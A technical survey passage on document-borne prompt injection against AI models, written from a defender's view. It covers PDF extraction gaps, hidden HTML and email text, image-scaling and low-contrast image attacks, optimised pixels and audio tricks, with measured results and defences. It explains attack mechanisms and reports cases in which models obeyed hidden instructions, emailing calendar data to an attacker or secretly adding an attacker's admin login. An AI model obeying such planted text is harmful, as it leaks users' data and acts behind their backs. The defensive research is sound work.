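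An invented paragraph violates soundness, and a missing exception clause violates completeness. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the correct summary or answer, so materiality depends on the task. The date in a letterhead hardly matters for a summary but may determine a legal deadline. A gateway often processes a document before the user asks about it, and must then treat nearly any difference in words, numbers or order as potentially material.

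### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming found 25 constructions that make a document's extracted text differ from its visible page. They call these constructions extraction gaps and sort them into four families.

**Semantic overrides** (3 gaps) replace visible text during extraction. In one example, the page shows "SAFE" but its ActualText attribute contains "FRAUD", so extractors that use the attribute return "FRAUD". Another version changes the ToUnicode table so that a code drawn as "R" is extracted as "A" wherever it occurs. Hidden-text filters miss semantic overrides because the text on the page is visible, and these filters look for text that a reader can't see, such as text that is white, tiny or off the page.

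**Hidden text** (11 gaps) is in the content stream but does not appear on the page. PDF has a text mode that neither fills nor outlines the letters, but many extractors still return the text. An attacker can also make text transparent, cover it with another object or put it on a switched-off layer.

**Reading-order splits** (3 gaps) involve only visible words, but the extracted text puts them in a different order. Suppose a page has two columns and three rows, which a person reads across as A B, C D, E F. If the file's drawing commands place the whole left column first, an extractor that follows their order returns A C E B D F. If the left column listed suppliers and the right column listed their account numbers, the model would receive all the right words but could match suppliers with the wrong accounts.

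**Font-decoding splits** (8 gaps) exploit the guesses extractors make when font information is missing. In one example, the page shows "ABC", but some extractors return "CAB" because the font has no ToUnicode table and its glyphs have misleading names. Other versions delete an entry from the font's description. Viewers still draw the page correctly, but some extractors read the bytes in pairs and return Chinese characters. Strict parsing at admission would stop several of these, because the standard requires most of the deleted entries.

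To compile the list, Liu and Ming had a language model go through a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and propose places where programs might behave differently. They treated the proposals only as hypotheses, built 532 groups of test files from them and ran these through open-source PDF programs. The programs' results differed for 154 groups, including 72 where the extracted text differed. Liu and Ming then merged groups with the same cause and kept only those whose visible page stayed stable, which left the 25 gaps. They found no close precedent for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

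### What parsers and commercial services did

Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF processing stacks, ten that draw pages and extract text and six that only produce text. Every gap worked on at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat exposed the fewest gaps, 9, and Pdfium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, exposed the most, 22.

They then sent one-page PDFs to seven commercial services in March 2026 and asked for a short summary or the answer to a factual question. A gap counted as exposed if the model presented the false text as part of the document in at least one of ten attempts. Of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task type that worked at least once, 161 worked at least eight times, so the low threshold made little difference. Control documents with the same visible text but no gap produced none of the false claims in 1,260 runs.

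| Service | Gaps exposed through the developer interface | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (different models on the two routes) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The planted text contained false claims and wrong answers but no commands, so the study measures whether false text gets into the model's answers, not how often a model would obey an instruction delivered the same way.

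Newer models have since come out, but the model seems to matter less than the software that prepares the PDF. Three Anthropic models of very different ability exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running a model locally didn't help either, since 16 gaps reached the model's input in the desktop program Ollama and 17 in LM Studio.

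Gemini's web chat exposed no gaps at first. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the attack page. The product still exposed no gaps at 40 or 80 pages, but at 120 pages it exposed 21 of the 25, including every semantic override and every kind of hidden text. The product probably reads short documents as pictures and switches to text extraction for long ones to save money, but this is an inference from its behaviour. The user gets no notice of the change. Anyone who tested only one-page samples would have concluded that the product was safe.

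### Filters, scanners and trained detectors

OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor for language model applications, is advertised as filtering out hidden prompts. In the tested configuration, its filters stopped three of the eleven hiding methods (near-zero font size, zero-height text and switched-off layers). Kimi's service removed most standalone hidden paragraphs, but it often missed hidden text that consisted of only a few characters attached to a visible code. Those characters changed the answer to a question about the code.

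Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind the gaps without extracting text or rendering pages. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic PDF, while rendering the pages and running text recognition on them took over 20 seconds on the same machine. The scanner caught all 25 gaps, as expected, because Liu and Ming wrote each of its rules for a particular gap. The test on ordinary documents, where nearly every finding is presumably a false alarm, was more informative.

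| Family | Share of 5,000 web PDFs flagged | Share of 4,722 academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font findings come mostly from LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, which often embeds fonts without a ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings by hand and found no attack. A gateway that blocked every flagged file would reject about one academic paper in fifteen for its fonts alone. The conference's reviewers objected that the rules can't be tuned to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The scanner is useful for deciding which PDFs need a closer look, as Liu and Ming recommend. It flags semantic overrides and hidden text rarely enough that a person could review every hit.

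Another approach is to train a detector on examples. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contained a hidden instruction. The rest were clean originals and "benign confounders", harmless variants of the same base documents that make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising traces of the generating software. They kept all versions of a base document in the same data split, so no detector was trained on a near-copy of a test file.

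| Detector | F1 on 2,919 test PDFs |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a filter for prompt injection, on extracted text only | 0.390 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| PDF structure only (better of two trained models) | 0.651 |
| Structure and extracted text together | 0.960 |

PromptGuard found only about a quarter of the injected files. The text it received did not show that the instruction had been invisible on the page. The combined detector missed 2 of 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless ones. It also gave every injected file a higher score than its matched confounder.

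A false-alarm rate of 4% is a problem when attacks are rare. If one PDF in a thousand carried an injection, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for each real one. Its accuracy on the injected files and their confounders alone was 95.9%, which implies that nearly all the false alarms were on confounders, about 8% of which it flagged.

A plain word-frequency model got a perfect score on the same test, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discount this result because the model had learned to recognise marker phrases that their own software wrapped around the hidden text. They removed such phrases before training the combined detector, which was still weak on some kinds of attack left out of its training. For instructions spelled out as acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner only 42.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The documents were all synthetic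 and one page long, and nobody adapted the attacks to evade the detector, so performance on real files could be much lower.

### Hidden text in email and web pages

HTML, the format of web pages and most emails, also separates content from appearance. The source contains the text, and style rules written in CSS decide what appears on the screen. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists ways to hide text in HTML, including zero opacity, tiny type, a cropping area of zero size and a position thousands of pixels off the screen. A program that collects text from the source without applying the style rules gets the hidden text as well. Murray searched the web and found hidden instructions in CVs, preprints, theses and personal websites. One website contained instructions for any model reading it to send its current data to an address the site's author controlled. A preprint contained instructions for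 AI reviewers to include a certain phrase, so that the preprint's authors could detect AI reviewers.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case that Barracuda, an email security company, published in October 2026. The email resembled ordinary internal mail, had the same sender and recipient address, and came from a public-sector domain with a trusted spam score. The reader saw a password-protected attachment and its password, but the email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the reader's AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden text instructing the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, and the report doesn't establish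 that the attack worked on any assistant.

A password-protected attachment is also a problem for admission, because a gateway can't check a file it can't open. The gateway should reject or hold such files. If an agent took the password from the email and opened the attachment itself, it would bring in the contents unchecked.

Most hidden text in phishing emails is meant to get past filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes retail-themed scams padded with invisible filler to evade spam filters. The senders layered several CSS tricks so that the filler stayed hidden even if a security tool undid one of them. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that researchers at Sublime Security found similar padding aimed at AI filters, in one case an entire romance novel in type too small to see, though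 they never saw it work. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* covers a campaign that used invisible characters to split up financial keywords. Microsoft warned that a filter may miss these keywords unless it reads an image of the message, but it also recommended stripping the characters before filtering, which a gateway's text path already does.

Hidden text is therefore weak evidence of prompt injection in particular, but it is rarely needed for a summary. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before an AI system receives the content, which seems right for email. The main loss is the preheader, the preview line that many newsletters hide in the message body. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* shows attackers hiding text in the same place, with an extra setting to make it invisible in Outlook.

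Web pages need more care because they hide menus until someone clicks and often place text off the screen for screen readers. An agent operating a page may need both. The gateway can keep such text but should mark it as invisible to the user.

### Choosing a canonical form

For each kind of document, the designer has to decide which version the model will receive.

| Canonical form | Main benefit | What it loses or leaves open |
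|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Fast, and normally exact for names, codes and numbers | Pictures and much of the layout, including tables; open to all four families |
| Rendered page | Keeps layout and excludes text that exists only in the file | Accessibility text, link addresses and some exact characters; slow on long files |
| Rebuilt clean file | Removes scripts, attachments and second formats | Signatures, forms and sometimes accessibility text; may copy the mismatch |
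| Both views compared | Can reveal differences in either direction | The most time; false alarms; someone must decide which view to use |

Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defence against these attacks, provided the system renders every page of every document. But rendering doesn't guarantee that the model and the user see the same thing. Murray found that a text-recognition program could read almost-white letters on a white background, which no person would notice, and had to blur low-contrast areas to prevent this. Text recognition also confuses similar characters, such as a zero and a capital O. These errors hardly matter in a summary, but they can send a payment to the wrong account.

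If a tool rebuilds a PDF by copying the old text layer into a new file, it removes the scripts and attachments but may keep a false ActualText attribute. To remove the mismatch, the tool has to draw each page as an image and create a new text layer by text recognition, which brings back recognition errors. The new file also loses chart descriptions written for blind readers, and any digital signature on the original does not cover the new file.

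To save time, Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the visible page with the extracted text only where a passage resembles one of a short list of suspicious phrases. For each match, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the passage, runs text recognition on that area and lists the extracted words that recognition did not find. If those words overlap with the suspicious phrase, it raises an alarm. The method does not depend on how the attacker hid the text, and it worked on all the hiding techniques Murray tried.

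The tool also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them and raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. But Murray had collected most of these documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch unusual wording. On 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, caused by non-English letters and very small type. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

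PhantomLint looks for hidden prompts and would miss much of what Liu and Ming describe. A changed invoice total doesn't resemble a prompt, so the tool would never compare it. A reordered table has the same words in both views, so the list of missing words would be empty. PhantomLint also doesn't look for visible words that the extractor dropped, so it can't test completeness. A full comparison would have to cover the whole page in both directions and account for word order, but ordinary columns and tables would then cause many more false alarms.

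A sensible compromise is to run a quick structural scan on every PDF, and to compare the rendered page with the extracted text when the scan finds something or when the model's answer could lead to a payment or another serious action. If the two differ, the gateway can deliver the text from the rendered page, but hold the file for human review when the difference affects a name, an amount or an account number.

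The gateway should send the model the text or page images it checked, not the original PDF. Many commercial services accept PDFs, but each runs its own extraction software, which may change without notice.

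## Images: resizing, re-encoding and hidden writing

If the gateway delivers a document as page images, the sender can no longer hide text in the file's structure, but the images also need a canonical form. An uploaded picture goes through about eight steps before a vision-language model processes it: decoding, rotation, flattening of transparency, removal of metadata, colour conversion, resizing, re-encoding and division into patches. The program that displays the picture to the user also performs some of these steps, often with different settings, and any difference can cause a view mismatch.

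### From upload to patches

Decoding turns an image file into a grid of pixels. An animated file contains several frames, and a service may pass only the first to the model while the user sees all of them. The gateway can reject animations or treat every frame as a separate image.

Phones often store a photograph as the sensor recorded it and add an orientation tag, which gives the angle for display. Some image libraries ignore the tag, so a page that looks upright to the user can reach the checker or the model sideways. Sideways writing is harder for models to read. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested models on harmful requests written in images. Turning the images by 90° lowered the share of requests fulfilled from 74.5% to 39.9% for Mistral Large 3 and from 18.0% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gateway should rotate the pixels and then delete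 the tag, because a later component may rotate them again if the tag remains.

In formats such as PNG, each pixel has a colour *F* and an opacity *α* between 0 and 1. A viewer blends the colour with whatever background *B* lies behind the picture:

displayed colour = *αF* + (1 − *α*)*B*

White letters on a fully transparent background disappear on a white page and stand out on a black one. The user may therefore see an empty picture while the model receives a sentence, because its image library fills transparent areas with black. Some software drops the opacity values, so colours stored in fully transparent pixels appear in the model's copy although no viewer would have displayed them. The gateway should blend every picture over one fixed background and show the user that version.

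Image metadata can include a location, comments, a caption and sometimes a thumbnail from before the picture was cropped. Users rarely look at it, so an application that copies the caption into the prompt gives the sender a hidden text channel. If the application needs a field, it should send that field through the text path. The gateway can delete the rest once it has applied the orientation tag and the colour profile, which defines the colours that the stored numbers represent. If one program applies the profile and another ignores it, two shades that look identical on the user's screen may differ in the model's copy. Converting every image to one standard colour space, usually sRGB, prevents this mismatch.

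Re-encoding saves the result as a new file. JPEG discards fine detail and can change the pixels slightly with every save, so repeated compression can break the rule that a second conversion should change nothing. A gateway can instead apply JPEG compression once, check the decoded result and deliver those pixels in a lossless format such as PNG. Resizing images to at most 1,000 pixels a side also follows the rule, because a second pass has no effect, whereas halving their size would shrink them again.

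Finally, the model's vision encoder divides the picture into patches, small squares often 14 or 16 pixels wide. Many services resize large pictures just before this step. The gateway should deliver images at a size the service won't change, because otherwise the service will resize them after the final check.

### How an image-scaling attack works

Suppose a service reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000. Each pixel of the small picture has to stand for a block of 4 by 4 pixels in the large one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. The share of pixels that survives is

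(1,000 × 1,000) / (4,000 × 4,000) = 1/16 = 6.25%

An attacker who controls those pixels controls the whole small picture. The remaining 93.75% can show a holiday photograph.

The user doesn't notice because a screen also usually shows a large picture at reduced size, and good display software averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose the attacker makes the one surviving pixel black (brightness 0) in a white block of 16 pixels (brightness 255). The user sees the average, 255 × 15/16, or about 239, which is a very light grey. The model receives pure black at the same spot, and a few thousand such spots spell out a sentence.

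Other methods combine several pixels. The table assumes the same reduction, the usual alignment of the two grids and no extra smoothing.

| Method | How it computes each new pixel | Share of pixels needed to fix the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Copies one pixel of the block | 6.25% |
| Bilinear | Averages the four central pixels | 25% |
| Bicubic | Weighs all 16, but the four central ones dominate | About 25% |
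| Area averaging | Gives all 16 the same weight | 100% |

In a common version of the bicubic formula, each of the four central pixels has a weight of about 0.32, and the weights of the other twelve are close to zero or slightly negative. Many libraries smooth the picture before shrinking it, which spreads the weights more evenly and makes the attack harder. With area averaging, the attacker can darken the result only by darkening the block as a whole, which would be visible on the user's screen.

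### Demonstrations on commercial systems

Researchers had used image scaling to attack older vision systems for years before anyone used it against language models in commercial products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and developer interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent product. In the command-line attack, the user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the scaled-down copy the model received contained an instruction. The model followed it and used a connected automation service to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The leak also depended on the service's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user.

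Libraries implement the same interpolation method differently, so the attackers first had to identify the implementation each product used. They sent test pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and studied the resulting distortions. For bicubic reduction, they chose a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels there, so that those areas turned red in the small copy while the letters of the hidden prompt stayed black. Trail of Bits published the tool but gave no success rates. A later talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), also covered using dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, to reveal hidden prompts.

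Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling them. If a system has to transform the picture, it should show the user the exact version the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead. A limit on dimensions works for an application that handles small screenshots but would reject most phone photographs, so a general gateway has to shrink pictures itself and show the result. A preview doesn't help when an agent opens pictures with nobody watching, so the gateway also needs to run text recognition and filters on the reduced image.

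*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) automates the search for such pictures. Its program makes small random changes to a picture of, for example, 4,368 by 4,368 pixels, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and scores the answer. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls as the visible change grows or the model becomes less certain. The program then adjusts the picture and tries again, up to 50 times. The abstract reports an attack success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for static attacks, which don't adjust to the model's answers.

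These figures are weak evidence about scaling. The results section reports 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two search methods, using 20 pictures. It has no results for a static attack and no control in which Gemini received the altered pictures without downscaling. A real scaling attack should depend heavily on the interpolation method, but success varied only between 86% and 92% across methods. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack generalises, but the changes may have confused the model at any size. They call the changes imperceptible, although the largest averaged about 56 of 255 brightness levels, and they report no test with human viewers.

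### Writing that appears when an image shrinks

Area averaging stops attacks that rely on a few heavily weighted pixels, but not writing made of broad light and dark areas. Fine texture hides this writing at full size, and averaging blurs the texture away, which makes the writing clearer.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, trained an image generator to hide instructions in scenes with busy textures, such as woven fabric, dense leaves or striped shadows. The generator arranged the light and dark areas to form the instruction. During training, an open model read each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64. The researchers kept a picture only if the model missed the instruction in the large version and found it in the small one.

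They then asked four commercial models to describe each picture in a fixed set of 300, including any text. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the hidden instruction at the reduced size but not at 512 pixels.

| Reduced size (pixels per side) | Average success over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 5.60% |

The danger is therefore mostly from thumbnails, and a gateway can avoid much of it by never sending the model very small copies. The test also measures only whether models read the instruction. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. Comparison pictures from a weaker method produced harmful actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases respectively,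 so the stronger method had only a small added effect.

In a separate test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence. Area averaging, a median filter, blurring, random masking, and JPEG compression followed by averaging each left the success rate between 67% and 69%. The researchers' own detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text in the full-size picture with the text in nine small copies, made at three sizes with three interpolation methods. It rejects the picture if words appear consistently in the small copies only. On 70 attack pictures, ScaleGuard lowered the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of the 70 matching clean pictures. After one round of training against the detector, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

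ScaleGuard reads each picture ten times, which takes a lot of computation for a busy service. A gateway that always delivers pictures at one size can compare only the original and the delivered copy.

### Writing in plain sight

An image can carry an instruction in plainly visible writing, in writing that people overlook, or in optimised pixels that contain no readable words. A defence that works against one of these can be useless against another.

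| Carrier | Resizing | JPEG compression | Added noise | Text recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly visible writing | Little effect until the letters are tiny | Little protection | Little effect | Usually finds it |
| Writing people overlook | Can remove it or reveal it | No effect on the textured scenes | Little evidence | Depends on contrast, angle and size |
| Optimised pixels | Weakens it | Weakens it strongly | Weakens it strongly | Finds nothing |

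Balakrishnan and colleagues tested visible writing by putting 1,000 harmful requests into 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images as black text on white, then telling four models to follow the instructions in the image. They turned off the providers' extra filters for the three commercial models. The table gives the share of requests that each model fulfilled. Because the user told the models to follow the image, this share measures how often they failed to refuse the user rather than whether they would obey an outsider.

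| Writing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8-pixel font | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10-pixel font | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20-pixel font | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| 20-pixel font with noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| 20-pixel font, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
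| 20-pixel font, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Noise and moderate blur had little effect on the attacks. Small fonts and heavy blur protected the models, but only because they made the writing hard to read, and a gateway that did this to every image would also make invoices and screenshots hard to read. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested misleading captions on two models that judge whether a picture is real. JPEG compression and downsampling made the attack more successful, partly because the models also made more mistakes on clean pictures.

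Text recognition is the natural defence here because it gives the filters the same words that the model reads. However, it would miss instructions that contain no writing, such as the injections NVIDIA's security testers have explored that use sequences of pictures in place of words.

### Writing that people overlook

In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues hid instructions in ordinary photographs. Their program divides a photograph into regions such as sky, pavement and people, picks a large, even region, and writes the instruction there in nearly the same colour. They tested the attack on GPT-4-turbo, an old model by late 2026. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the output specified in the hidden text instead of describing the photograph.

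Twelve versions of the instruction, written in plainly visible neon purple, succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The best low-contrast method set all the letters in a slightly brighter version of the region's average colour. It succeeded 41% of the time, and 64% when the text also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them. Without the extra brightness, the rate for this longer text fell to 18%. Matching each letter's colour to the patch behind it succeeded at most 25% of the time, and blending the letters in pixel by pixel at most 10%.

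Better camouflage therefore made the attack less successful, and the same pattern appears in newer models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that lowering the contrast of injected text cut success from 47% to 0% on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Nagaraja and colleagues did not test whether people noticed the writing, so it's unclear how much camouflage would hide it from them. They also sent the photograph without accompanying text, so no user request competed with the hidden instruction.

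A better model may read hidden text more easily. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found in a preliminary test that larger open models were better at following instructions written in a picture.

In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced an attack of this kind called InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that it worked to varying degrees on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker puts a picture with near-invisible writing in a public code repository, and the model reads the writing when a developer asks for a feature based on that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page on a website. Without telling the developer, the model also added a member login with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

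DeepKeep also found that skewing the writing or distorting its perspective defeated scanners based on text recognition, while the models still read it accurately. This is plausible, because many text-recognition programs expect straight lines of print. But DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and Davison gives no success rates, number of trials or names of the scanners. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that tilting text by 30° roughly halved attackers' success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 but left it unchanged on GPT-4o.

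The announcement describes some of the writing as white on white. Unlike a PDF, a picture holds only pixels, so letters in exactly the background colour leave no trace. The shades must therefore differ slightly, and software can amplify the difference. A gateway can run text recognition on straightened copies and on a copy with increased contrast, as long as it also checks the image it will deliver. Words that appear only in the high-contrast copy are a good reason to hold the picture, because honest senders rarely make text too faint for people to see.

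### Pixels that carry an instruction without words

An attacker with access to a model's vision encoder can put an instruction in an image without using any written words. *Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an image of random noise and a harmful instruction in text. A program computes the embeddings of both and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until some of the image's embeddings are close to those of the words. A person sees only coloured noise, but the model treats the image much like the typed instruction.

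The attack requires access to the encoder and the component connecting it to the language model, so Geng and colleagues tested only open models. They paired each image with a harmless typed request for a detailed "hypothetical response". LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters gave harmful help for 81.3% of the instructions in one collection and 86.6% in another, compared with 2.7% and 23.8% when the researchers typed the same instructions. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five answers was harmful, so all these rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

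Adding fresh random noise to the images largely stopped the attack. At the strongest noise level, its success rate on the first collection fell from 81.3% to 5.9%, because the model no longer recognised the instruction. Geng and colleagues did not test JPEG compression or resizing.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*. They made limited changes to ordinary pictures so that a model would carry out the attacker's task instead of the one the user typed. The table shows the results for BLIP-2, an older open model, with images they had optimised on a different model.

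| Defence | Success on everyday photographs (MSCOCO) | Success on ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.08% | 93.20% |
| Random resizing and padding | 24.51% | 38.83% |
| Small random rotation | 18.63% | 29.13% |
| JPEG compression | 8.82% | 19.42% |
| Combining answers to several randomly masked copies | 0.98% | 0.97% |

The attack transferred poorly to the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where it succeeded on 12.75% of the everyday photographs even without a defence. The attacker must also know the user's exact question in advance. For now, optimised pixels are mainly a danger to applications built on open models or their close relatives.

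JPEG compression takes little computation and most photographs lose little from it, so it makes sense to include one pass in the canonical form for photographs. The measured protection may not last, because the researchers optimised their pictures without the compression, and an attacker who knows the gateway compresses images can include that step in the optimisation.

Optimisation can also restore writing that blur has made unreadable. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, took 50 harmful requests that had worked as typed text but failed as heavily blurred images on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed each pixel by at most 32 of 255 levels to move the image's embeddings closer to those of the words. The success rate rose from 0% to 28% on Claude and from 0% to 10% on GPT-4o, although the images still looked much the same. When the writing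 was very small instead of blurred, GPT-4o could read many more of the requests but refused most of them, and only one succeeded. A gateway therefore shouldn't treat a picture as harmless just because its text-recognition program, or a person, can't read the words.

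## Audio and video: hidden signals, background speech and transcripts

Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a transcribing pipeline, a speech-recognition program turns the recording into text, and the language model receives only the text. In a direct audio model, an encoder turns short stretches of the recording into embeddings or into tokens from a fixed audio vocabulary, and the model answers without producing a transcript first.

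### What a gateway can inspect

OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the pipeline for applications that need to inspect or change the text between stages. The transcript can then go through the text path, so the filter and the model receive the same string.

The transcript may still differ from what a person heard. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes commands buried in noise that speech systems recognise and people don't. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on commercial speech recognition made without access to its internals. But when such an attack works on a transcription pipeline, the hidden words appear in the transcript, where a filter can check them and the user can read them.

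With a direct model, the gateway can inspect the incoming sound and the outgoing answers and tool calls, but not how the model interpreted the speech. OpenAI's Realtime interface can supply a transcript, but a separate recognition model produces it, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as a "rough guide". A filter that checks the transcript may therefore check different words from the ones the voice model acted on. In one of OpenAI's examples, the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly interprets the phrase as "auto accident". A developer's forum post, *Gemini Live API*, reports the same problem with Google's service. The user said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model answered the question about the wifi.

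The transcript may also arrive after the model has begun to answer, because transcription runs independently of the model's response. A gateway that relies on the transcript has to hold back tool calls until it arrives.

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) suggests getting the transcript from the voice model itself, through a second request outside the conversation. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as using the separate recogniser when the request includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it includes the whole conversation. This method should reduce accidental errors, but it is a poor security check because audio designed to mislead the model may also make its transcript wrong.

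OpenAI's GPT-Live combines the two designs. A live voice model talks to the user and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. A gateway can check what goes to the backend, but by then an instruction that the voice model picked up from a hidden signal could look like an ordinary request. Microsoft advises developers to put a trusted service between users' devices and its realtime audio interface. That service would be a good place to run the gateway in any of these designs.

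### One form for sound

Decoding turns an audio file into samples, which are numbers that record the sound wave thousands of times a second. The next step is usually to mix the channels down to one. For a stereo recording with left channel *L* and right channel *R*, the mix is (*L* + *R*)/2, so anything with opposite signs in the two channels cancels. Suppose an attacker combines loud music *a* with a quiet spoken command *h*:

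*L* = *a* + *h*,  *R* = −*a* + *h*,  so (*L* + *R*)/2 = *h*

A person wearing headphones hears music over a faint voice, while the model receives only the voice. A mono mix much quieter than either stereo channel is therefore a warning sign.

Mixing audio can also destroy evidence of its source. Some telephone recordings keep each party on a separate channel, and online meeting software normally receives a separate stream from each participant. The gateway should label these channels and streams first and keep them separate.

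Resampling gives every recording the same number of samples per second. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so OpenAI's sample session, at 24,000 samples a second, covers sound up to 12 kHz. If a program converts a recording from 48,000 samples a second to that rate by dropping every other sample, a frequency *f* between 12 and 24 kHz reappears at 24 − *f* kHz. A 20 kHz tone, which most adults can't hear, becomes a clearly audible 4 kHz tone. This is the audio version of the image-scaling attack, and filtering out everything above the new limit before dropping samples prevents it.

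Such a filter also removes ultrasonic commands from uploaded files. It can't stop the ones that an attacker plays into a live microphone. In the method called DolphinAttack, the speech *x*(*t*) controls the strength of a carrier tone above 20 kHz:

*s*(*t*) = [1 + *d* · *x*(*t*)] · cos(2π*f*t)

Here *f* is the carrier frequency and *d* the depth of modulation. A microphone's response is slightly non-linear, so its output also contains a small amount of *s*². Because cos² equals ½ plus a tone at twice the carrier frequency, *s*² contains

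½[1 + *d* · *x*(*t*)]² = ½ + *d* · *x*(*t*) + ½*d*² · *x*(*t*)²

The middle term is the spoken command at ordinary speech frequencies. When software receives the recording, the command is already in the same frequency band as the user's voice. A filter that removed the command would also remove the user's words, so only the microphone hardware can keep it out.

The gateway can level the volume by multiplying the whole recording by one number, chosen so that the average power reaches a fixed target. Repeating this step changes nothing, provided the first pass did not clip any peaks. Automatic gain control, which turns up quiet passages, is riskier because it can amplify background speech between the user's sentences.

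The last steps are to separate the speakers and write a transcript with a speaker label and a time for each passage. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference lists a transcription model that returns speaker labels, although OpenAI will shut it down on 26 February 2027. These labels group passages by voice but don't establish who is speaking. They belong in fields separate from the transcribed words, because anyone can say "Speaker one approves the payment" and that sentence will appear in the transcript.

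### Echo, pitch, speed and volume

Some attacks on audio models need only a basic sound editor. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) turned harmful requests into synthetic speech and played them to three models, either unchanged or with an echo or a different pitch, speed or volume. These attacks are jailbreaks because the user is the attacker.

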